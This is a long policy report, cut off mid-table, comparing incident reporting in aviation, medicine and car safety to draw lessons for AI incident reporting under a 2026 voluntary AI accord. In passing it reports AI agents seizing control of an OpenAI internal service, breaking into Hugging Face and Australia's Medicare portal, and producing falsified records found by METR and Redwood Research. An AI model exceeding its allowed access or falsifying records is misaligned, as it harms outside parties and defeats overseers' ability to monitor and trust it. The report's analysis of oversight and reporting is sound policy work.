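On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new voluntary accord. The other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

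The accord sets out four voluntary steps. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an independent external auditor, who assesses whether the controls are effective. A board committee then evaluates reports from the internal and external auditors.

The 2023 commitments had no such auditor, so this is an improvement. But the auditor reports to the board, which could learn about a serious failure and still not tell regulators, rivals or victims.

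Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. A company that breaks it may face bad publicity or an angry president, but no legal penalty for the breach itself. Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the whole enterprise. The accord also leaves open whether its steps will become law.

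Trump also said of the companies that "they're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have the expertise to do this and might want to expose one another's failures. But they can't inspect one another's logs, and a company that exposes a rival risks being exposed in return.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, which is one part of the plan. The deadline is separate from the federal measures on incident reporting that began in October.

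## Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation is the best example for defenders of voluntary reporting. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send more than 100,000 reports a year to a confidential US system, including accounts of their own mistakes, though no law requires them to. The system was created in response to a crash that a warning from another airline might have prevented.

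### The warning before TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was about 44 nautical miles away. The captain took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet immediately, although the chart showed a minimum of 3,400 feet until a point the plane had not yet reached. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard.

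Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996) identifies the airline as United. That January, United had started a programme that let pilots report incidents anonymously, and had promised not to punish them. The crew used it to report what had happened.

The airline then contacted the Dulles control tower and sent its own pilots a notice about checking minimum altitudes, according to *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US air accidents. Several of the airline's other pilots had read the chart correctly, so it did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control, any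 recommendations for changes. No system existed to pass the notice on to TWA's pilots.

The notice might well have saved the TWA flight. About half an hour before the crash, the pilot of another flight asked the controller about a similar clearance, learned the minimum altitude and landed safely. If the TWA crew had known about United's near miss, they would have had good reason to ask the same question.

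But the FAA already knew about the underlying problem, because TWA and the US Air Force had both told it that pilots could misunderstand "cleared for the approach". The NTSB listed the FAA's failure to act as a contributing factor in the crash. Witnesses also told investigators that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. A better reporting system could reduce that fear and spread a warning like United's, but it could not make the FAA act on the warning.

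### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The FAA announced a reporting programme in May 1975. It soon decided that people would not trust an agency that could also punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. It therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but doesn't regulate airlines, to receive the reports. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 with FAA funding.

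FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe the process:

1. Anyone who sees a safety problem can fill in a form online or on paper. Most reporters work in aviation, but the system is open to everyone. A strip on the form carries the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.
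3. If a report describes a hazard that needs attention, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation that can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy. It destroys the original report and puts an anonymous version of the selected cases in a public database.

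A pilot who breaks a rule can use the receipt to avoid a fine or a suspended licence. If the FAA learns from another source that the pilot broke the rule, it can still record a violation, but it waives both penalties if the pilot reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been unintentional, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA does not waive penalties for crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unqualified or incompetent.

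Under these rules, reporting is often in a pilot's own interest. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude may not know whether a controller noticed. Reporting the mistake carries little risk, because the FAA can't use the report as evidence except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Reporting also removes most of the penalty if the mistake is discovered. The promise of confidentiality seems sound too. The FAA states that nobody's confidentiality has been breached since NASA took over.

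The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 106,087 in all of 2023. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has collected over 2.3 million. February 2026 was a quieter month, with 8,846 reports, 69% of them from pilots. NASA issued 36 alerts that month, about one for every 246 reports.

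Some alerts lead to small, useful fixes. After a 2023 alert, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway. NASA also credits the reports with helping to shape the 1981 Sterile Cockpit Rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

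### The duty to report

US aviation makes reporting mandatory for its most serious events. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that certain occurrences require notification to the NTSB, and that a report to NASA does not replace any report that other rules require. A NASA presentation (2016) describes ASRS as complementary to the FAA's and NTSB's systems. US aviation therefore combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, although people often cite it as a success for voluntary reporting.

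Europe puts more weight on mandatory reporting. In *Safety Culture*, Paylor (2007) describes a British system that has mandatory reports to the regulator as its top layer but also depends on reporters not fearing punishment. A 2003 EU directive required member states to set up mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting and to exchange what they learned. Under its successor, Regulation 376/2014, aviation workers must report listed types of events, and airlines and national authorities must also provide voluntary channels for other safety concerns.

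### Denmark's change in 2001

Denmark's experience shows how much it can matter to protect people who report safety problems. Danish pilots were reporting problems to the regulator before 1997, but the law did not protect them from prosecution or keep their reports from the press. In 1997 the regulator had to release the contents of reports under the country's freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*.

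In 2001 the Danish parliament voted unanimously to make it illegal to fail to report a safety problem, and illegal for the authorities to disclose the reports. Prosecutors could not use a report against the person who filed it. According to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper by Denmark for ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, reports of problems in flight operations rose by more than 75%.

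The change in air traffic control was much larger. According to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, reports rose from about 15 a year before the reform to more than 900 in the first year after it. If the number of reportable events stayed the same, at least 98% had previously gone unreported. The true figure could be lower, because the new law may also have widened the range of events that people had to report. The increase lasted. The regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and averaged about 3,700 a year over roughly the first five years.

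Denmark introduced a duty to report, confidentiality and immunity together, so these numbers can't show how much each contributed. Reports had earlier halved when the regulator had to reveal them, which suggests that confidentiality mattered a great deal. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern elsewhere, with reports falling sharply or stopping after a threat of exposure. *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) found that a US programme for air traffic controllers also brought in far more reports than before, without a duty to report. Protection therefore probably accounted for much of the increase in Denmark.

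Polinsky and Shavell object that a duty to disclose can discourage companies from looking for problems. This objection may apply less to the Danish duty, which covers people who see many of the problems while doing their jobs. An air traffic controller, for example, can't easily avoid noticing that two planes have come too close.

The reports also helped the regulator choose where to act. They showed that runway incursions, in which someone enters a runway without permission, mainly involved leisure pilots at one airport with a complicated layout. The regulator ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported incursions by private aircraft rose from 23 that year to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 by 2006. The campaign may have reduced incursions, but pilots may also have reported more of them at first because of the publicity and fewer once it faded.

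### What the reports can't measure

Voluntary reports can reveal a hazard but not how common it is. The FAA warns that ASRS reports are mostly unverified, that some groups report more readily than others, and that people should not generally use the data to measure trends. Reports to ASRS fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so we can't infer from the drop whether each flight became safer.

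A rise in aviation incident reports, like a rise in AI incident counts, can be a good sign. The Swiss regulator FOCA processed 14,972 incident reports in 2025. It attributes the rise since 2019 mainly to a better reporting culture, though the count alone is not enough to confirm this.

Staff also need time to read the reports. Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that analysts fully processed only 20% of reports and that the system's funding had been flat since 1997.

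### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the NTSB then examined existing data on the airport's traffic and found 15,214 close approaches between helicopters and commercial planes from October 2021 to December 2024, about one for every 62 commercial flights. In 85 cases, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

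NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the data came from "a voluntary safety reporting system that FAA could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The investigators could calculate a rate because they had measured distances and a count of all commercial flights, which pilots' written accounts don't provide.

People had also warned the FAA directly. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* describes an earlier near miss in which a plane came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. A working group set up afterwards recommended moving or removing the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that officials reviewed close calls case by case, which would have made it harder to see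 how often they happened.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations among the collision's causes. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* also found that the Army had taken only a limited part in safety reporting systems. The NTSB wants the Army to ask its helicopter pilots what stops them from reporting, and the FAA to publish a database of close encounters.

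A new duty to report would have done little here unless someone also had to analyse and respond to the reports. ASRS can't order anyone to fix a hazard. A law could require the recipient of each serious alert to say within a fixed time what it will do, and make someone responsible for reviewing all the alerts together. OpenAI showed the same weakness when it restarted its tests soon after agents seized control of an internal service.

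### How far the comparison fits AI

Pilots report partly to protect themselves, and AI engineers have no similar incentive. They don't need a government licence that a regulator could suspend, so immunity like the FAA's would do little for them. They have more to fear from their employer, so the nearest equivalent would be a confidential channel outside the company, with legal protection against retaliation. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed such a channel as part of a voluntary AI reporting system modelled partly on ASRS.

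Immunity could matter more to the companies, but a regulator can waive only the penalties it can impose. The FAA can reward candour because it has detailed rules and punishes people who break them, so the success of voluntary reporting in aviation depends partly on mandatory rules. AI developers have fewer such rules to break, and a regulator's leniency would not stop a victim from suing.

The FAA's immunity excludes accidents and crimes. The break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal harmed or exposed outsiders, so they resemble the events that aviation authorities investigate more than those that pilots report for immunity. The seizure of OpenAI's internal service is closer to the events reported to ASRS. Aviation's experience supports a protected channel for events like the seizure, but gives little support for letting a developer decide whether to disclose a break-in.

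A plane crash is also very hard to hide. Investigators usually know whose plane it was and can check whether anyone had reported the hazard beforehand. AI failures are often much less visible, as the RubyGems and Medicare cases showed. Evidence can also disappear. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack.

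People in aviation also have a reason to report a mistake before someone else does, because others may have seen it. Two pilots may see the same mistake, and so may a controller who works for a different employer. When an AI agent misbehaves inside a developer's own systems, all the witnesses may work for the developer, which also controls the logs.

Airlines have some reason to help one another avoid crashes, because a crash can frighten passengers away from flying in general and bring new rules for every airline. This is partly true of AI developers, since a serious failure at one company could lead to restrictions on all of them. But a developer may also gain from a rival's failure. A detailed report can also reveal how the company that files it trains or tests its models, whereas United's warning about a confusing approach would have given TWA no commercial secrets.

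## Adverse event reports for drugs, medical devices and hospitals

Medicine provides the best measurements of under-reporting. Researchers can't tell from pilots' reports how many mistakes go unreported, but they can search patients' medical records for harm and check whether it was reported. They usually find that most of it never reached the reporting system.

### How researchers count unreported harm

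When a medicine seems to have harmed a patient, a doctor can report the suspected adverse drug reaction to a national office that monitors drug safety. Many countries rely on doctors, nurses and pharmacists to decide which reactions to report.

Researchers measure under-reporting by choosing a group of patients and looking for every adverse reaction those patients had, for example by reading all their records. They then check which of these reactions appear in the reporting system. If they find 200 reactions and the system holds 12 of them, under-reporting is 94%.

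The method has errors in both directions. Researchers miss reactions that nobody wrote down, which makes under-reporting look lower than it is. They may also count illnesses that the drug did not cause, which makes it look higher. *Comparison of hospital episodes with 'drug-induced' disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared British hospital records from 1996 to 2000 with reports to the Yellow Card scheme, the UK's reporting system, for 20 types of reaction. For some types the scheme had no matching reports, but for at least one it had 30% more reports than the hospitals had cases. This means that the hospital records were incomplete or that the two sources classified reactions differently. An estimate for a single reaction is therefore less reliable than the pattern across many studies.

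### Side effects of drugs

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 studies from 12 countries that had made this kind of comparison. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the results ran from 82% to 98%. At 82%, 18 of every 100 reactions are reported, and at 98% only two are. A regulator therefore can't correct for under-reporting by multiplying its reports by a standard number, since the right number would be about 6 at the lower rate and 50 at the higher one.

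Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often, but not reliably. In general practice, five studies put under-reporting at 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, under-reporting of serious reactions was still 95%. The median was 85% in another 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs.

*Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, still relies on the 94% figure, though much of the evidence behind it is more than 20 years old. The review also gives reporting rates for severe reactions. Over six years, Canada had 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin blisters and peels away, and only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. One Australian centre, by contrast, submitted reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs.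 That centre may be unusually diligent, but its record suggests very high under-reporting isn't inevitable.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis is so severe that it is hard to blame the Canadian result on doctors failing to notice that something was wrong. They may not have suspected a drug, may not have known that they could report the reaction, or may not have thought a report worth the time. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review, which had found that under-reporting was strongly related to what health professionals know and think about reporting.

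The decision rule for companies also applies to doctors. A doctor who reports a side effect spends time on a form, and the benefit goes to other doctors' patients. If the doctor doesn't report it, nobody is likely to find out. Immunity like that of US pilots would make little difference, because a side effect often isn't anyone's mistake and the doctor faces no penalty.

### Harm inside hospitals

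The Office of Inspector General (OIG) of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has twice measured how much harm hospitals' own systems record. It studied patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. To participate in Medicare, hospitals must track harm to patients and analyse its causes, but federal rules don't specify how.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospital in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and doctors then reviewed 420 flagged cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. Some were unavoidable, so 302 is not a count of errors. OIG inspectors then described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system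 had recorded it.

All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system, but the systems had recorded only 14% of the events. They had recorded just two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unrecorded cases included four patients who bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs.

The inspectors repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in July 2025. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives the main finding in its title, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports the details. The two studies compare as follows:

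| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Harm events found | 302 | 299 |
| Events hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Recorded by the hospital | 14% | 35% |
| Not recorded | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Recorded events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 with enough information |

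Hospitals seem to have improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The later study found that they missed 49% of events if they had recorded all the unclear ones, and 65% if they had recorded none of them. It also gave hospitals credit for a wider range of systems.

That wider range may be the most useful part of the result for AI. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the events that hospitals recorded, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Neither method depends on employees choosing to report. OpenAI similarly learned of the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal by searching its old records, not from an employee's report. AI developers will probably learn more about how often their agents misbehave from regular searches of the logs than from a reporting form for staff.

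An auditor could use the inspectors' method on a random sample of an AI developer's logs. The inspectors needed fewer than 800 patients to estimate how much harm hospitals nationwide were failing to record. The auditor would need a safeguard against falsified records like those METR and Redwood Research found. A sample of that size could also easily miss very rare failures.

### Why hospital staff did not report

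Fear of punishment, which dominates the discussion of aviation, hardly appears in the 2012 findings. The largest group of events, 62% of the total, went unreported because staff probably did not think they were reportable. Hospital administrators gave these reasons most often:

- Nobody had made an obvious error (12% of all events).
- The harm was an expected outcome or side effect (12%).
- The harm was small, or staff had put it right (11%).
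- The event was not on the hospital's list of events that staff must report (9%).
- Events of that kind happened often (8%).

A further 25% were events that staff usually reported but had not reported this time. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them. If staff had reported all of these events, the share recorded would have risen from 14% to 38%, and most of the harm would still have gone unrecorded.

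These explanations came from administrators looking back about two years, not from the nurses and doctors who had not reported the events. An administrator may prefer to tell a government inspector that staff misunderstood the rules than that they were afraid. However, the pattern of reporting supports the administrators' explanations. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Falls are sudden and obvious, and hospitals train staff to report them, while catheter infections develop slowly and are so common that they can seem like a normal part of care.

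Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, where staff treated the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in as technical problems to fix. People who see odd behaviour from agents every day may stop thinking of it as a failure, just as nurses may stop noticing catheter infections.

The obvious remedy is to define more clearly what hospitals should report, and in 2012 HHS OIG recommended a national list of potentially reportable events. In 2025, it found that hospitals were still using narrow definitions of harm and recommended that federal agencies agree on shared ones. Of the events hospitals missed in the later study, staff had not considered 46% to be harm, and another 18% were not ones the hospital normally recorded.

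*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) advises governments to begin AI incident reporting with a tightly defined set of harms, because broad criteria can bury important reports under trivial ones. The danger, as the hospital studies show, is that people tend not to report what isn't on the list. Bommasani and colleagues propose to address this by reviewing incident reports often and widening the criteria when new risks appear. But reports about listed harms may contain few clues about unlisted ones, so reviewers would also need another source, such as a sample of logs.

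### What hospitals had to tell the government

Hospitals were required to keep only an internal record, if any, of most of the events in these studies. The law also required them to report some events to a government body. A federal programme cuts Medicare payments by 1% for hospitals that don't routinely report certain infections, and in October 2018, 26 states and the District of Columbia required reports of specified kinds of harm.

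HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) tracked the 94 harm events that hospitals had recorded. ("CMS" is the federal agency that runs Medicare.) The law required hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. They reported four of the nine infections they had to report to the federal programme and one of the eight events they had to report to states. Two of the events they did not report to states contributed to patients' deaths.

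Confusion probably explains part of this. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' doctors concluded that it had developed more than three days after admission. The mistake happened to favour the hospital, and such mistakes are a risk whenever the organisation that must report an event also decides whether it meets the reporting threshold.

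Hospitals did seem to report more when they had a duty to. They reported a third of the events they had to report and only 9% of the others (seven of 79). The samples are tiny, though, and the inspectors could not count voluntary reports to patient safety organisations because the law keeps those confidential. The one-third figure also overstates how well the mandates worked, because it leaves out reportable events that hospitals never recorded. In the older study, which included such events, the states received at most three of the 35 reports they should have received.

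Nursing homes also underreport adverse events, even falls, the kind that hospital staff recorded best. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* lists a September 2025 finding that nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a Medicare patient in hospital. Such falls are hard to overlook, so ignorance of them is a poor explanation for the missing reports.

### The duty on device manufacturers

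Companies that make medical devices have a much stricter duty. When a manufacturer learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could injure someone, it must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 30 days. The manufacturer has five working days if the public needs protection from an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. MedTech Dive notes that importers and certain health facilities must also report, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

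Other governments require faster reports. According to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*, a manufacturer must report a death linked to its device within 10 days in the EU and Canada, 15 days in Japan and 24 hours in China. The EU allows two days for a serious threat to public health.

Manufacturers supply more than 95% of the medical device reports in MAUDE, the FDA's public database. Health facilities contribute about 0.5% and voluntary reporters about 0.7%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*.

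Manufacturers receive complaints from many hospitals, so they can see patterns that no single doctor could. Unlike doctors, they can employ people to write reports, and they face penalties for not reporting. But a report about a faulty device can reduce its maker's sales and lead to lawsuits, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect loses only time. We should therefore expect doctors to forget or not bother to report, and manufacturers to hesitate even when they know about a problem.

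Manufacturers can also file the required reports while obscuring what happened. *Why are there deadly drugs?* documents cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported to regulators. MedTech Dive reports that entries in the device database often omit details and misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. The FDA's reporting requirement already covers medical devices that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined 943 reports on these devices and also found extensive gaps in the data.

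### Late reports

In March 2025 *The BMJ*, a medical journal, published a study by Alexander Everhart and colleagues of how well manufacturers met the 30-day deadline. It covered all 4,432,548 first reports that manufacturers sent the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. For each one, the researchers compared the date on which the company said it had learned of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives the results:

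| Time taken | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Dates missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's announcement says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but more than half of those had missing or invalid dates and may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. These included about 600,000 reports, 1,004 of them about deaths, and two-thirds took more than six months.

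Three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the study sent 54.8% of the late reports: Becton Dickinson (25.2%), Medtronic (19.5%) and Dentsply (10.1%). Only a few companies miss the deadline on a large scale, so the late reports are not evidence that it is impossible to meet.

Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025) describes a glucose monitor that accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its maker had sent other reports about the monitor on time, but sent all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told AHCJ that such batches suggest some manufacturers may be "sitting on this information", though perhaps without bad intentions (*Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says*, 2025).

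Becton Dickinson, however, says that after an inspection in March 2020 it searched 2 million service records going back to 2018 and reported the events it found. If that is right, many of its reports were late because it had failed to recognise the events earlier, and the FDA received them only because the inspection made the company look again. A regulator that punished every late report equally would discourage such searches.

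The study can't measure how many events manufacturers never report, because it had no independent count of device failures. It also relied on manufacturers' own dates for when they learned of an event, so a company could make a late report look punctual by giving a later date.

Weak enforcement is probably a bigger problem here than weak detection. The FDA can calculate most delays from its own database, so the chance of discovery, *p*, is high once a report arrives. But a high *p* achieves little if the penalty, *F*, is small in practice. The FDA already has powers ranging from product seizure to criminal prosecution, and Everhart and colleagues want it to use them. They also suggest that it refuse reports without a date and publish a list of the worst offenders, which would cost very little.

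Enforcement needs staff as well as powers. AHCJ reports that the US government dismissed about 180 people from the FDA's device centre in February 2025, though it later reinstated some. Everhart expected the cuts to fall hardest on staff who monitor devices already on sale, because manufacturers' fees pay for many reviewers of new devices.

### How a few reports can reveal a new danger

A reporting system that misses 94% of events can still be useful. Suppose a million people take a new drug and one in 10,000 suffers sudden liver failure. A trial with 3,000 people would probably have no cases. Once the drug is on sale, there are 100 cases, and the regulator receives reports of six. If liver failure is otherwise almost unknown among such patients, six reports about the same drug are enough to start an investigation.

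The same system could easily miss a much larger harm. Suppose another drug raises its users' yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.5%. Among a million users, it would cause 5,000 heart attacks a year on top of the 10,000 that would have happened anyway. Doctors couldn't tell which ones the drug caused, and few would think to report any of them. To detect the harm, researchers would have to compare people who took the drug with similar people who didn't.

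AI failures probably divide in the same way. A handful of reports could reveal that agents sometimes break into other companies' systems, because almost nobody would regard that as normal. But a chatbot that gave slightly worse medical advice than its predecessor might harm far more people without producing a single useful report. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* for adverse event reporting in AI, partly because many risks may appear only after release. That is a good argument for collecting reports of strange failures, but ordinary ones also need systematic measurement.

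A few reports are useful only if they reach someone who will act on them. In 2021 Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam that muffled their noise was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* and ProPublica found that Philips had collected thousands of adverse event reports before it notified the FDA. Philips had plenty of warning despite heavy under-reporting by patients and hospitals, but it delayed passing on reports that the law already required it to send to the FDA.

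## Defect and crash reports for cars and consumer products

Two separate mandates require car makers in the United States to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. One covers possible defects of any kind, and the other covers crashes involving automated driving. The crash mandate is the closest existing model for AI incident reporting because it makes companies report what happened while their software was driving. The older defect mandate shows what can go wrong after the regulator receives the reports.

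### The TREAD Act

In 2000, Americans learned of a series of fatal crashes in which the tread had peeled off Firestone tyres, many of them on Ford Explorers. Ford had already been replacing such tyres in other countries without telling NHTSA. Congress responded that year with the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act, which let NHTSA require early warnings from manufacturers instead of relying on drivers to complain.

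Manufacturers file these warnings every quarter. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) explains that the warnings include counts of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealers' reports. NHTSA can't trace a count to a particular car without asking for more information. Manufacturers also submit individual documents, including every claim or notice of a death or injury, and "field reports" describing particular failures. They must also report foreign recalls of similar vehicles, a requirement aimed at cases like Ford's.

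### How NHTSA missed the ignition switch

In some General Motors (GM) cars, a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, and the power steering, power brakes and air bags stopped working. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. The inspector general linked the switch to more than 110 deaths.

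NHTSA had been receiving clues since 2003. By the time of the recall, the agency had received about 15,600 field reports and 2,000 death and injury reports from GM on the affected models, along with 9,266 complaints. Most of these probably concerned other problems, but some described the defect exactly. In 2005, a GM employee reported that a Chevrolet Cobalt had stalled on a highway when the employee's knee hit the key holder. The same year, NHTSA received a copy of a letter to GM in which a Cobalt owner called the fault "a safety/recall issue if there ever was one".

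GM filed the employee's report under "Engine and Engine Cooling", a very similar report from 2007 under "Electrical", and a bulletin about the same fault under "Steering". The regulations offered only 24 codes, though an average vehicle may have more than 15,000 components. When manufacturers asked which code to use, NHTSA would let them decide.

After a fatal Cobalt crash, a Wisconsin state trooper searched NHTSA's website and found five complaints about Cobalts whose ignition had switched off while they were moving. The trooper concluded that the key had probably slipped in this crash too, which would explain why the air bags had not opened. GM sent NHTSA the trooper's report in June 2007, more than six years before the recall. Two NHTSA employees reviewed it, but neither recorded the link between the ignition and the air bags.

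That November, an NHTSA panel considered investigating air bag failures in the Cobalt and another GM model. A staff member had linked the failures to four deaths. The panel decided not to investigate and didn't record why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had wrongly blamed unworn seat belts and the cars having left the road. NHTSA asked the employee who had proposed the investigation to keep monitoring the problem, but that employee left in 2008 and nobody took over.

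### Why the reports didn't help

The auditors found that the office could not keep up with its reports. One employee was the first to read every consumer complaint, about 330 a day in 2014, and spent roughly half the day on other work. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about 44 seconds per complaint. The employee passed about 10% of the complaints to eight specialists. Three specialists who handled air bag cases had no training in air bags.

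NHTSA also ran statistical tests on the manufacturers' counts, but the staff who interpreted the results had no background in statistics. They had not worked out what the tests would show if there were no defect, so they couldn't tell a real warning from chance. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. Over the next two years, NHTSA received thirteen field reports that may have concerned the ignition switch. Staff read only one before the recall, and noticed only afterwards that the software had skipped the rest.

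NHTSA seldom checked whether the reports were complete. It could inspect manufacturers' records but had never used that power, and the head of the defects office told the auditors the office relied on the "honor system". Staff said some manufacturers wrote phrases such as "strange odor" to avoid classifying an incident as a fire. One manufacturer left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA employees had asked it about inconsistencies by early 2012, but the agency took no action until the company admitted the omission in October 2014. NHTSA also discovered in 2004 that a maker of recreational vehicles wasn't filing the required data, but waited almost ten years to act.

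The audit did not examine whether GM told NHTSA everything it knew, so it can't settle how to divide the blame between them. Hindsight also makes the trooper's report look easier to spot than it was among tens of thousands of complaints a year. But NHTSA had the report and two of its employees had read it, so a stricter reporting duty on GM would not have fixed NHTSA's handling of it. In a follow-up audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that NHTSA's defects office had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out.

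### The 2021 order on automated driving

The quarterly reports were of little use for automated driving. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the reports don't show which vehicles have automated systems, and that they cover a death only if someone has already alleged a defect. They also arrive too late for investigators to examine a crash while the evidence is fresh.

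In June 2021 NHTSA therefore issued *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which requires companies to report individual crashes. It sent the order to 108 companies, including car makers, software firms and ride-hailing companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it, so it is clear which firms are covered.

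The order covers driver-assistance systems, which can steer and control speed at the same time but need the driver to pay attention throughout, and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. A company must report a qualifying crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, even if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact.

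NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, sets these deadlines:

| Most serious result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
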